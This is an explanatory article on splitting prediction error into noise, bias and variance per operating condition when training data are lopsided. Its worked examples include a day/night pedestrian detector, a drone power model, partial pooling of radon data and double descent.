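# Bias and variance when training data covers operating conditions unevenly

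## Error, bias and variance within an operating condition

A machine-learning model learns from examples, which seldom cover all conditions of use equally well. Suppose a carmaker builds a pedestrian detector, a program that takes a camera image and returns the probability that a person is in it. The engineers train one detector on 10,000 images from daytime drives and 100 from night drives. It makes few errors on new images with the same mix, but only about one in a hundred of those images was taken at night, so the detector could do badly at night without raising the average error much.

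Statisticians divide prediction error into bias, variance and noise. Bias is error that stays the same however often the engineers retrain the detector on new data. Variance is error that changes with the particular images they collect. Noise is error that arises because the image doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Each calls for a different remedy. When the data are this lopsided, it makes more sense to work out the three separately for day and night than for the model as a whole, which is the usual textbook approach.

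### Training, validation and test data

Engineers divide their images into three sets. The learning algorithm fits the detector to the training images. The engineers then use the validation images to choose between versions, such as a larger and a smaller one, and evaluate the chosen version on the test images. The sets must stay separate because a model adapts to any data used to fit or select it. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, therefore count any data used to decide when to stop training as development data, and reserve the word "test" for data not used in building the model.

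They also warn against using the number of rows as the sample size. In their example, 600 short stretches of brain recording come from 30 people, so the sample size is 30 if the claim is that a model works on new people. By the same reasoning, a hundred night frames from two drives are closer to two examples of night driving than to a hundred, because frames from the same drive share weather and streets.

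Having few images from a condition makes both the model and the measurement of its error less reliable. If 15 of the night images go into the test set, one extra mistake raises the measured night error rate by almost seven percentage points. Baygin and colleagues distinguish this measurement uncertainty from the variance of the model. A very large test set can give a precise error rate even for a very unstable model.

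### Conditions, coverage and exposure

An operating condition is a definable set of circumstances in which people use the model, such as night driving, flight in winds above a given speed, or text in Gujarati. The full set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work is its operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from the car industry and now has legal force. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the ODD of an automated driving system as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function", including environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended several neighbouring definitions but not this one. A United Nations forum has also adopted rules for automated driving (UN News, 2026). These require manufacturers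 to describe the ODD, including its weather and lighting, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

An ODD can exclude night driving. The glossary entry in Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a driverless vehicle that runs only in daylight, inside a fixed area, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A shortage of night images is not a defect for that vehicle, but it is for the carmaker's detector, because the car will drive at night.

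Aviation engineers describe the same thing with numbers. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) list the parameters that matter, which for an optical sensor include brightness, contrast and blur. They give each parameter a permitted range and, where relevant, add how often its values occur over a period of time.

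A condition's exposure is how often it occurs in use. Its coverage is how much training data it has and how much of the variety within the condition those data contain. Night makes up about 1% of the carmaker's images but might make up 20% of the driving in use. Because the test drives take place during working hours, the two shares are almost certain to differ.

### Splitting the error at one input

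The derivation used in machine learning comes from *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992). It starts from a single input $x$, here one particular night image. Let $y$ be 1 if a person is there and 0 if not. The same image can arise from different scenes, so $y$ may vary even with $x$ fixed. Let $f^*(x)$ be the average of $y$ over all scenes that would produce this image. No prediction from the image alone has a lower expected squared error than $f^*(x)$.

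Now let $D$ be the training set and $f_D(x)$ the prediction of the detector that the engineers get from it. Hold $D$ fixed for the moment and write the error as two pieces:

$$y - f_D(x) = \big(y - f^*(x)\big) + \big(f^*(x) - f_D(x)\big)$$

When we square both sides and average over $y$, the cross term disappears because $y - f^*(x)$ averages to zero by the definition of $f^*$. The result is the average of $(y - f^*(x))^2$, which does not depend on the model, plus the squared distance between the detector's prediction and the best prediction.

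The next step needs some imagination. Suppose the carmaker sends its drivers out again, collects another 10,000 day images and another 100 night images, trains a second detector, and then does this over and over. Let $\bar f(x)$ be the average of all those detectors' predictions for the one image. Split the remaining distance in the same manner:

$$f_D(x) - f^*(x) = \big(f_D(x) - \bar f(x)\big) + \big(\bar f(x) - f^*(x)\big)$$

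Square this and average over training sets. Again the cross term disappears, this time because $f_D(x)$ averages to $\bar f(x)$. Putting the pieces together gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f_D(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f^*(x))^2\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(\bar f(x) - f^*(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(f_D(x) - \bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

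For example, suppose 80% of the scenes that could produce this night image contain a person. The best prediction is then 0.8, and the noise is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The retrained detectors return 0.5 on average, so the squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09. Their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The expected squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.29, and more than half of it is noise.

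The technical meanings of variance and bias are easily confused with the everyday ones. Variance here is how much one prediction changes from one training set to the next, not how unevenly a single detector's mistakes are spread over the test images. Bias is a distance from the best prediction and does not imply prejudice. In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2024) classify the many uses of the word "bias" and separate systematic error from unequal treatment of groups, as in "racial bias".

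Geman and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff between bias and variance with a simple predictor that averages the answers of the $k$ training examples most similar to the new input. When $k$ is the size of the whole training set, the model is rigid and makes the same prediction for every input. That prediction barely changes from one training set to another, so variance is low, but it is usually badly wrong because bias is high. When $k$ is 1, the model is flexible and copies the answer of the nearest example, which gives low bias and high variance. In the classical picture, reducing either bias or variance increases the other, although very large networks can depart from this in a pattern called double descent.

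### From one input to a whole condition

The formula holds at each input, so it also holds on average over any collection of inputs. Take all the images that occur in condition $c$, weight them by how often they occur there, and average each term:

$$\text{Error}_c = \text{Noise}_c + \text{Bias}^2_c + \text{Variance}_c$$

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) does this for population groups, and the algebra is the same for day and night. The deviations have to be squared before they are averaged. A detector whose probabilities are too high on lit streets and too low on unlit ones might have an average deviation of zero over the whole night and still have a large night bias.

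The averaging assumes that $y - f^*(x)$ still has mean zero at each input within the condition. This holds when the input reveals the condition, as a dark image reveals night, but it can fail otherwise. For example, suppose a model predicts stopping distance from camera images that don't show black ice. The best prediction from an image averages over icy and dry roads, so it is always too short on ice, and the cross term no longer vanishes. Comparing the model with the best prediction for that image *on ice* removes the cross term. The shortfall then counts as bias, which no amount of training can remove while the ice stays invisible.

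Suppose the carmaker's detector has these errors, again invented:

| Condition | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Night | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

If the conditions don't overlap and between them cover all use, overall error is the sum of the condition errors, each multiplied by its exposure $p_c$:

$$\text{Error} = \sum_c p_c\,\text{Error}_c$$

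A test set with the same mix as the training data has 1% night images, and on it the detector's error is about 0.042. The error at night is five times the error by day, but it raises the total by less than 0.002. Halving the night error would lower the total by 0.001, which few engineers would notice. With the real exposure of 20% night driving, the same detector's error is 0.072, and halving the night error lowers it by 0.02. Part of the problem is therefore that the test set's mix differs from the road's, and weighting each condition by its real exposure corrects that part. Weighting doesn't help with a condition that is also rare on the road. Freezing fog with an exposure of one in a thousand barely changes the overall figure at any error rate the detector is likely to have, however much a collision in freezing fog matters.

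The weights can also be chosen. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, analyse a single linear model that serves two groups of people and minimises a weighted sum of their errors. If 90% of the population is in one group, the natural starting weight for that group is 0.9, but someone who cares about the smaller group can set both weights to 0.5. They also prove that fitting the model to limited data can raise one group's error and lower the other's while making the weighted total only slightly worse. A nearly unchanged total is therefore weak evidence that each group's error is nearly unchanged.

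### When the answer is only right or wrong

A car has to either brake or not brake, and engineers often score a detector by counting its mistakes. This measure is called zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The sum above applies to squared error. Zero-one loss has several rival decompositions, and *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, by Domingos, gives the one closest to the squared-error version.

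Domingos replaces the average prediction with the most common one, the answer that a majority of the retrained detectors would give. At a given image the bias $B$ is 0 if that majority answer matches the best possible answer and 1 if it doesn't. The variance $V$ is the share of retrained detectors that disagree with the majority. The noise $N$ is the error rate of the best possible answer. With two possible answers, the expected error at the image is

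$$c_1 N + B + c_2 V$$

where $c_2$ is $+1$ if the majority is right and $-1$ if it is wrong. The factor $c_1$ is twice the share of detectors that give the best answer, minus one.

Variance is subtracted from the error when the majority of detectors is wrong, because every detector that disagrees with the majority is then right. Suppose a night image certainly contains a person, so the noise is zero. If six detectors in ten miss the person, the bias is 1, the variance is 0.4, and the error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the detectors were more consistent and nine in ten missed the person, the variance would fall to 0.1 and the error would rise to 0.9. By day, when the majority is usually right, the same disagreement would increase the error.

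Averaged over a condition, the formula becomes

$$\text{Error}_c = \mathbb{E}_c[c_1 N] + \mathbb{E}_c[B] + \mathbb{E}_c[(1-2B)\,V]$$

and the last term can be positive by day and negative at night for one and the same detector. This has a practical side. Engineers often train several models and let them vote, which reduces variance. On images where the majority is right, voting removes mistakes. On images where the majority misses the pedestrian, voting makes the miss more certain. An engineer who checks only the overall error rate would see an improvement and could easily have made the night worse. Domingos also finds that the benefit of disagreement shrinks as the number of possible answers grows, since a detector that breaks with a wrong majority may just pick another wrong answer.

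Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, treated negative variance as a defect of an earlier proposal and built a decomposition without it. Domingos replies that variance in the unified version is never negative, although it can either add to or subtract from the error. This effect comes from measuring error by counting mistakes, so any decomposition has to account for it somewhere.

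### Four problems that look alike

"There isn't enough night data" can describe several situations, and the decomposition separates them fairly well.

The carmaker has too few night images. A different hundred could have produced a detector that behaves noticeably differently after dark, so its variance at night is high. *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* (2026) proves that, for a statistical estimator comparing risk between groups, the variance multiplied by the smaller group's share of the data approaches a constant as that share goes to zero. Halving an already small share therefore roughly doubles the variance. An image detector need not follow the same rate, but its night variance should also rise as the share of night images falls.

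If the carmaker had no night images at all, retrained detectors might all return "no person" for every dark image. Variance would then be close to zero, and nearly all the avoidable error would be bias. Agreement between detectors is therefore little evidence that they are right in a condition missing from their training data. The detectors might instead disagree at random; Geman and colleagues call the results of flexible methods essentially unpredictable when the methods have to extrapolate. There would be no night test images either, so testing would not reveal the errors before the car was driven at night. One response is to narrow the domain in which the model is used. Kaakai and colleagues describe an aircraft component whose specified range for take-off begins 1,300 feet below sea level. Take-off data from below sea level are too scarce for machine learning, so they start the learned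 model's domain at zero feet.

Label imbalance is a different problem from uneven coverage of operating conditions. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 day images and 50 of the 100 night images contain a pedestrian. The labels are then balanced at night, but by day images without a pedestrian outnumber those with one by nineteen to one. A detector that always answers "no person" would be right 95% of the time by day and half the time at night. Repeating the pedestrian images until the two labels were equally common across the dataset would still leave only 100 distinct night images to learn from.

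Finally, the noise term may be larger at night. Baygin and colleagues write it as a function of the input, so it can differ between conditions. Even with 10,000 night images to match the 10,000 day images, the night error could stay permanently higher.

### A camera that records too little light

Suppose the carmaker finds that most night errors come from unlit roads, where the sensor returns nearly black images. On some of these roads, a verge with a person in a dark coat produces exactly the same pixel values as an empty verge. Say a person is present in 30% of the scenes that produce one such image.

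With more night images, the detector's estimate of that 30% figure becomes very accurate. Variance goes to zero, and the squared error settles at the noise level, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A more flexible model can't get below that either, because it still returns one value per image and the two scenes produce the same image. Under zero-one loss, the best answer is "no person", which misses every pedestrian who stands there. Domingos's formula also allows weighting a missed pedestrian more heavily than a needless stop, which can change the best answer to "brake". The car then brakes whenever it gets this image, and seven times in ten the verge is empty.

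Changing the input does lower the error. Brighter headlights, a longer exposure or a thermal camera would give the two scenes different readings, which would reduce the noise even though the road was just as dark. Noise therefore depends on the sensors, and its other common name, "irreducible error", is accurate only for the inputs the engineers have chosen. The carmaker could also take unlit roads out of the ODD.

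A dark image can still contain the information needed to detect a person. If the person's coat is one or two brightness levels away from the verge, that difference is in the image even though nobody looking at the screen could see it. A detector may fail because it is too rigid to use the difference, which is bias, or because it had too few examples to learn it, which is variance. A more flexible model can reduce the first kind of error, and more data can reduce the second.

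The labels need the same care as the sensor. If annotators label pedestrians from the black images, they will miss many of the people in them. When the detector misses the same people, its output will match the labels, so the measured night error will be low. To measure the error that matters on the road, the engineers need labels from a source other than that camera, such as a second sensor or a staged scene where they know who was standing on the verge.

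## Why one complexity setting cannot suit every condition

A complexity setting is any choice that trades bias against variance, such as the size of a network, the length of training, or the number of similar examples that a simple predictor averages. Engineers usually try several values and keep the one with the lowest validation error, so the whole model gets a single value. The case against expecting that value to work well everywhere has three premises:

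1. Variance in a condition rises as its training data get thinner.
2. Bias in a condition depends on how intricate the true relation between input and answer is there.
3. The same complexity setting applies in every condition.

If the first two premises hold, the setting that minimises error will usually differ from one condition to the next. A single setting chosen for the lowest average error then falls somewhere in between, so the same model overfits in some conditions, where it is too flexible, and underfits in others, where it is too rigid.

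*Heteroskedastic and Imbalanced Deep Learning with Adaptive Regularization* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small neural network that learns a curve from a single input. The curve oscillates on the left half, where data are plentiful, while data on the right half are rare and noisy. Regularisation, a penalty on steep or complicated fits, controls the network's flexibility. A uniformly weak penalty lets the network fit the noise on the right, but a uniformly strong one flattens the real oscillations on the left.

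A single complexity setting can fail simply because the curve being fitted is more intricate under some conditions than others. Banerjee and Sarkar (2026), in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, fitted a network with 16 hidden units to 1,000 noisy points, equally dense everywhere, from a curve that oscillates quickly near zero and slowly further out. The network followed the slow part well but smoothed away the fast oscillations.

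### The best width for local averaging

The argument is easiest to check on a model with one number to set. Suppose a drone maker wants to predict how much power its drone draws at a given wind speed $x$. It averages the power readings from all test flights in which the wind speed was within $h$ of $x$. The window's half-width $h$ is the complexity setting, and a smaller $h$ makes the model more flexible.

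Let $f(x)$ be the true average power at wind speed $x$, $s^2$ the variance of the noise in one reading, and $n$ the number of flights per unit of wind speed. The window is $2h$ wide, so it holds about $2hn$ flights. The average of $m$ independent readings has variance $s^2/m$, which gives

$$\text{Variance} = \frac{s^2}{2hn}$$

The bias comes from flights at slightly different wind speeds. At a distance $u$ from $x$, the true power is approximately

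$$f(x+u) \approx f(x) + f'(x)\,u + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(x)\,u^2$$

If the flights are evenly spread over the window, the slope term cancels, because the flights on one side raise the average as much as those on the other side lower it. The curvature term doesn't cancel. The average of $u^2$ between $-h$ and $h$ is $h^2/3$, so the average prediction is off by $f''h^2/6$. Leaving out the noise, which no choice of $h$ can change, the error is

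$$\text{Error}(h) = \left(\frac{f''h^2}{6}\right)^2 + \frac{s^2}{2hn}$$

The even spread matters here because plain local averages have an extra bias term where the density of the data rises or falls (Fan, 1992, *Design Adaptive Regression*). Fitting a straight line inside the window, instead of taking an average, removes this term.

Widening the window raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives the best half-width:

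$$h_{\text{best}} = \left(\frac{9\,s^2}{2\,n\,f''^2}\right)^{1/5}$$

The best window is wider where data is sparse or readings are noisy, and narrower where the curve bends sharply. Its width is inversely proportional to the fifth root of the amount of data, so with a hundredth of the data, the best window is only 2.5 times as wide.

At the best width the variance is four times the squared bias, so a window $r$ times as wide as the best one multiplies the error by $(r^4 + 4/r)/5$. A window twice the best width has 3.6 times the lowest possible error, and a window half the best width has 1.6 times. Small departures from the best width raise the error very little in either direction, but making the window much too wide (too rigid) raises it more than making it too narrow (too flexible) by the same factor.

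### A common and a rare condition

Now suppose the drone maker has 10,000 flights in calm air and 100 in strong wind, and that each condition covers one unit of wind speed on a rescaled axis. Let $f''=6$ and $s^2=2$ in both, so that they differ only in how much data they have. The squared bias is then $h^4$ and the variance is $1/(hn)$. Ignoring windows that straddle the boundary between the conditions, the errors come out as follows:

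| How the drone maker chooses the half-width | Half-width | Error in calm air | Error in strong wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for calm air | 0.120 | 0.00104 | 0.0835 |
| Lowest average error over all flights | 0.138 | 0.00109 | 0.0730 |
| Lowest error with equal weight on each condition | 0.263 | 0.00518 | 0.0428 |
| Best for strong wind | 0.302 | 0.00862 | 0.0414 |

The width with the lowest average error is slightly too wide for calm air, where the error is 4% above its minimum, and far too narrow for strong wind, where it is 76% above. At that width, a prediction in strong wind uses about 28 flights when it should use about 60.

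As with the pedestrian detector, this barely affects the average. Validation error includes the noise, so it would be about 2.0018 with the shared width and about 2.0014 with the best width for each condition.

If the drone maker gives both conditions equal weight when it chooses the width, the error in strong wind comes within 3% of its minimum, but the error in calm air rises to five times its minimum. This weighting affects only the choice of width and is separate from weighting the training examples. Compared with the narrower window, the wider one chosen this way adds 0.004 to the error in calm air and reduces the error in strong wind by 0.030, so its average error in use is lower once strong wind makes up more than about 12% of flying.

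Milder imbalances do less harm. With 1,000 flights in strong wind, the width with the lowest average error gives an error in that condition only 18% above its minimum. The effect also depends on how smooth the true curve is. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodchikov (2022), in *Local convergence rates of the nonparametric least squares estimator*, assume only that the curve has a limited slope, so it may have corners. The bias then grows in proportion to $h$ instead of $h^2$, and the best width grows with the cube root of the scarcity instead of the fifth root. If data is a hundred times scarcer, the best window is about 4.6 times as wide. They conclude that with any single width, the estimate converges more slowly than necessary somewhere.

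### When the rare condition is the underfitted one

The number of flights appears only in the product $n f''^2$, so ten times the curvature exactly offsets having a hundredth as many flights. By this formula, scarce data alone does not imply that a model will overfit.

Suppose the power curve bends ten times as sharply in strong wind, perhaps because the motors are close to their limits, so that $f''=60$ there. The best half-width is now 0.120 in both conditions, so the shared setting suits both, but the error in strong wind is still 0.104, a hundred times the error in calm air. An engineer who saw that error and the small number of flights might suspect overfitting and widen the window to 0.302, which would make the error in strong wind about eight times as large. To reduce the error, the drone maker needs more flights in strong wind, or a model that makes better use of the ones it has.

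Strong wind has twenty times the curvature, so its best window is narrower than the best window for calm air, 0.091 against 0.120. The width with the lowest average error is 0.100, so the model underfits in strong wind and overfits in calm air. The error is about 2% above its minimum in strong wind and 6% above its minimum in calm air, which are smaller increases than before. Errors in strong wind are now large enough to affect the average even though those conditions make up only 1% of the flights. If the engineers had tuned the width on calm flights alone, the error in strong wind would be 21% above its minimum.

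Deep and Deep (2026), in *Local Gaussian Correlation in the Tails*, found both patterns in one set of simulations. They estimated how strongly two quantities, such as the returns on two shares, move together in different parts of their range. Each estimate drew on hundreds of observations in the middle of the range and as few as seven at the extremes. Most of the error at the extremes was variance, and the standard deviation of the estimates was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of contributing observations, as the first premise predicts. But in one extreme corner, where the correlation changed steeply and about seven observations contributed, the bias was about 0.60 and the standard deviation about 0.48. We therefore can't tell from scarcity alone whether variance or bias is the larger problem.

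### Choosing the setting locally

The third premise is open to objection because the drone maker doesn't have to use a single width. It could use 0.120 in calm air and 0.302 in strong wind.

Fan and Gijbels (1992), in *Variable Bandwidth and Local Linear Regression Smoothers*, fit a straight line to the data in each window and let the window's width vary with location. Their best width depends on the density of the data, the noise and the curvature through the same fifth root as above. They prove that, in large samples, the best variable width never has a higher error than the best constant one. The inputs can be rough. If an engineer misjudges the density by a factor of two, the width changes by a factor of only 1.15, which would raise the error in the drone example by less than 5%.

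The curvature has to be estimated, which is difficult in a rare condition because there is little data. Lepski's rule avoids this step. It starts with a narrow window around the point of interest, where the estimate is noisy but has little bias, and then widens the window in steps. As long as the bias stays small, the wider estimates should agree with the narrower ones to within the noise. When a wider estimate differs by more than noise can explain, the rule stops and keeps the last acceptable width. Where data are sparse, the estimates are noisier, so the rule allows larger differences and the window can grow further.

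Banerjee and Sarkar apply Lepski's rule to neural networks. For each prediction, they train a small new network on only the nearest training examples, using the rule to choose how many. On their oscillating curve, networks trained on the nearest 5 points had a median squared error of 0.003, against 0.023 for the single network. These 5-point networks followed the fast oscillations but were rough where the curve was smooth. Networks trained on 20 points were smoother there but followed the fast oscillations less closely. Choosing the number of points with Lepski's rule gave a lower median error than always using 5 or always using 20.

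That comparison favors the local method because the single network was very small. In later experiments, the single network had four or eight layers of 64 units, and on the same curve, with more data and more noise, its best versions came much closer to the local fits. When the inputs lay on a three-dimensional surface in a 30-dimensional space, single networks had the lowest error on two of the four test functions, and on one of these every local version did worse than every competing method. The local method also requires a lot of computation, because several networks must be trained for each prediction, and all the training data must remain available.

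Choosing the width locally can also reduce accuracy. Banerjee and Sarkar cite a 1997 proof by Lepski and Spokoiny that any method that adapts point by point to an unknown smoothness loses a logarithmic factor in accuracy. Deep and Deep compared local widths with a single global width in their setting. With 5,000 observations and moderately strong correlation, local widths lowered the error by 13–14% where the correlation varied across the range. Where the correlation hardly varied, they raised the error by 2–14% across the sample sizes tested. Local widths also did worse wherever fewer than a few dozen observations contributed to an estimate, so local tuning is least reliable in sparsely covered conditions, where it seems most needed.

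Cao and colleagues vary the setting within one network by dividing the training examples into groups and giving each group its own regularisation strength. When the network predicts a number, the strength per example is proportional to the group's density raised to the power −2/5, so a group with a hundredth of the data gets about 6.3 times the penalty. Their full formula also lowers the penalty where the true curve bends sharply, but curvature is hard to estimate with many inputs, so the practical version treats it as constant. When the noise is equal, that version always penalises a rarer group more heavily, which would be the wrong direction for the drone whose power curve bends twenty times as sharply in strong wind.

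### Separate models and expert sub-networks

Engineers could also train a separate model for each condition. The drone would lose almost no useful data this way, because a local average in strong wind doesn't use the calm flights anyway. The carmaker's pedestrian detector would lose a great deal, because a night model would have to learn what a person looks like from 100 images, without the 10,000 day images that contain most of that information. The car would also need a reliable way to decide which model to use at dusk.

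Pooling all the data has the opposite weakness. *Borrowing Strength Across Stores* (2026) analyses a retail chain that estimates customer demand in many shops. One model fitted to the whole chain is stable, which helps when a shop has little data. But when the shops differ, it converges on a compromise that matches none of them, so it is biased for every shop. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) examines models that predict how people respond to a treatment. It finds that this kind of error is most likely when groups are unevenly represented in the pooled data and regularisation is strong. The error may be negligible for large, well-represented groups.

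Another option is to train several models and combine their predictions. *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that such combinations generalised more reliably than one pooled model in earlier experiments on data from distinct clusters. This held for neural networks, random forests and regularised regression.

Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts network. A component called the router sends each piece of text to a few of the network's many sub-networks, or experts, as *Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025) describes. The experts divide the work loosely, rather than one handling Gujarati and another English, each with a suitable complexity. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that experts serve several subject areas at once but are used more for some than for others. The experts most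 associated with an area received a share of its text that was 3.65 to 26.01 percentage points higher than their share of text from other areas.

Experts also bring back the problem of scarce data, because an expert that the router seldom uses gets too little training signal, according to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026). The usual remedy is a penalty that pushes the router towards using all experts equally. A strong penalty can harm the main task because it works against specialisation, which is the reason for using experts.

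### Partial pooling

Between one shared model and fully separate ones lies partial pooling, which pulls each condition's estimate towards the shared estimate and pulls hardest where data are scarce. The simplest case is estimating an average for each condition. Let condition $c$ have $n_c$ measurements with average $\bar y_c$, and let $\bar y$ be the average over all conditions. Let $s^2$ be the variance of measurements within a condition and $\tau^2$ the variance of the true averages between conditions. The partially pooled estimate is approximately

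$$\hat y_c = w_c\,\bar y_c + (1-w_c)\,\bar y, \qquad w_c = \frac{n_c/s^2}{n_c/s^2 + 1/\tau^2}$$

With no data, a condition's estimate is the shared average, and with a lot of data it stays close to the condition's own average. Gelman and Pardoe (2004), in *Bayesian measures of explained variance and pooling in multilevel (hierarchical) models*, call $1-w_c$ the pooling factor. It is 0 when each condition is estimated separately and 1 when all conditions share one estimate.

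Gelman and Hill's textbook chapter *Multilevel linear models* applies the method to measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 houses across 85 Minnesota counties. The county with the highest average, Lac Qui Parle, had only two measurements. After adjusting for the floor where each measurement was taken, the standard deviation of log radon was 0.76 within counties and 0.33 between them. A county's own data therefore start to outweigh the shared average at about 0.76²/0.33² ≈ 5 measurements.

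The formula amounts to a bias–variance tradeoff for each county. A county's own average has no bias and a variance of $s^2/n_c$. The shared average has almost no variance, but its squared bias is $\tau^2$ on average over counties. Treating the shared average as known, the radon figures give these expected squared errors:

| Measurements in the county | Weight on its own average | Own average only | Shared average only | Partial pooling |
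|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.289 | 0.109 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.116 | 0.109 | 0.056 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.109 | 0.010 |

Partial pooling has the lowest error in every row, and its advantage over a county's own average is largest where data are scarcest. However, these errors are averaged over counties, and partial pooling can be less accurate than the county's own average when a county is unusual. With two measurements, a county whose true level is more than about 2.2 standard deviations from the shared average would be estimated more accurately from its own data alone. The same applies to a condition that is both rare and very different from the others, such as freezing fog.

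The method also assumes that the amount of data from a condition is unrelated to the value being estimated. This was false in Minnesota, where counties with more measurements tended to have lower radon levels, so pulling a poorly measured county's estimate towards the overall average tends to make it too low. Gelman and Pardoe add the uranium content of the soil to the model, so that each county's estimate moves towards the level expected for its soil instead of the statewide average. The carmaker could do the same with a measured light level. It would still need more than two conditions, because day and night alone give almost no information about $\tau$, the typical difference between conditions.

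### One setting with uneven effects

A deeper objection to the third premise is that a model with a single complexity setting can still smooth by different amounts in different places.

Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodchikov prove this for a simple method that applies the same slope limit everywhere. Among all curves whose slope never exceeds 1, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared errors on the training data. If the fitted curve is wrong by an amount $t$ at some point, it stays wrong over a stretch about $t$ wide, because both it and the true curve have limited slopes and the gap between them can't close at once. An error over a stretch with many examples would add so much to the squared error that the method would have chosen another curve, but the same error can remain where examples are few. The typical error is the $t$ at which $t^2$ times the expected number of examples within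 $t$ of the point equals the logarithm of the sample size. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The method therefore gets the benefit of a locally chosen width without any tuning. The theorem covers one input and differences in data density, but not differences in intricacy. The engineer still has to set a slope limit high enough for the steepest condition.

*Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (Zhang and Wang, 2022) considers curves that are more intricate in some regions than in others. It studies a network that sums the outputs of many sub-networks and is trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights that has one strength for the whole network. Zhang and Wang prove that this penalty is equivalent to one that favours using only a few sub-networks. The network can then fit detail where the curve is intricate and stay simple elsewhere. With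 a well-chosen penalty strength and enough layers, its error falls almost as fast as that of the best possible method, even for these curves.

Local averaging with a fixed window can't do this. It is a linear smoother, meaning that each prediction is a weighted sum of the training answers, with weights that don't depend on those answers. *A new approach to locally adaptive polynomial regression* (2024) states that linear smoothers fail to adapt to local smoothness. For curves that may jump, the error of the best linear method falls as the sample size to the power −1/2, compared with −2/3 for the best method of any kind. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes 100 times the data with the best linear method and about 32 times with the best overall. The network theorem applies to smoother curves, where the gap is much narrower. Even so, the drone example uses the class of models for which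 the argument is strongest, and its percentages don't carry over to neural networks.

Banerjee and Sarkar accept these results but point out that guarantees like Zhang and Wang's concern the error averaged over all inputs. A network can achieve the best possible average rate and still be badly wrong in a small region, such as the carmaker's night images. The guarantees also apply to the network that minimises the training objective exactly, which ordinary training may not find.

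## Whether the argument holds for large neural networks

The argument for uneven fit assumes that error follows a U-shaped curve as flexibility increases, and that the curve's lowest point can differ between conditions. Large neural networks often break this pattern. Many have more adjustable parameters than training examples and fit the training data perfectly, but still predict well on new data. If a larger network always had a lower error, engineers could use the largest practical network in every condition and would not have to compromise between day and night.

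### Double descent

As a model gets larger, its test error can fall, rise to a sharp peak and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The peak occurs at the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly.

Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, calculate bias and variance separately for two simple models. One is linear regression with a parameter for each input feature. The other is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second. In both models, variance alone produces the peak, and bias stays finite. Past the threshold, widening the network reduces both bias and variance, so the usual tradeoff between them disappears.

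The variance comes from directions in the data that the training examples barely cover. A direction is a combination of features, such as "dark and wet at once". At the threshold, the training examples hardly differ along at least one direction. In one of Rocks and Mehta's simulations, their spread along it was about 0.006 times the spread of new data. The model has to estimate a slope from this narrow range, so a little noise changes the slope a lot and causes large errors on new inputs further out. With many more features than examples, the training data miss some directions completely but cover the remaining ones fairly well. Variance then falls, but the missed directions add bias because the model has learned nothing about them.

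For linear regression the formulas are short. Let $\rho$ be the number of features divided by the number of training examples, and $s^2$ the variance of the noise. Let the true relation be linear, and scale the answers so that their variance without noise is 1. With almost no regularisation,

$$\text{Bias}^2 = 0, \quad \text{Variance} = \frac{s^2\rho}{1-\rho} \qquad (\rho<1)$$

$$\text{Bias}^2 = \left(\frac{\rho-1}{\rho}\right)^2, \quad \text{Variance} = \frac{\rho-1}{\rho^2} + \frac{s^2}{\rho-1} \qquad (\rho>1)$$

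Both expressions for the variance go to infinity as $\rho$ approaches 1.

### A separate peak for each condition

Rocks and Mehta treat the training data as one population, but their formulas also apply to separate conditions in a simple case. Suppose the drone maker now predicts power from 400 sensor readings. Of these, 200 vary only in calm air and are otherwise zero, and the other 200 vary only in strong wind. Linear regression then splits into two independent problems, each with its own threshold at 200 flights. With a noise variance of 0.1, the errors are:

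| Flights in the condition | Squared bias | Variance | Error without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 180 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

With 10,000 flights in calm air and 100 in strong wind, the same model is far below the threshold in calm air and past it in strong wind. The average error over all flights, including noise, is only about 0.11. Adding 80 flights in strong wind would increase the error there, and it would fall sharply only with many more.

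This example exaggerates the effect. A penalty on large coefficients would flatten the peak, and real networks share most of their features between conditions. But the example shows that double descent in the average error doesn't guarantee the same curve in every condition. Experiments are needed to determine whether large networks behave this way.

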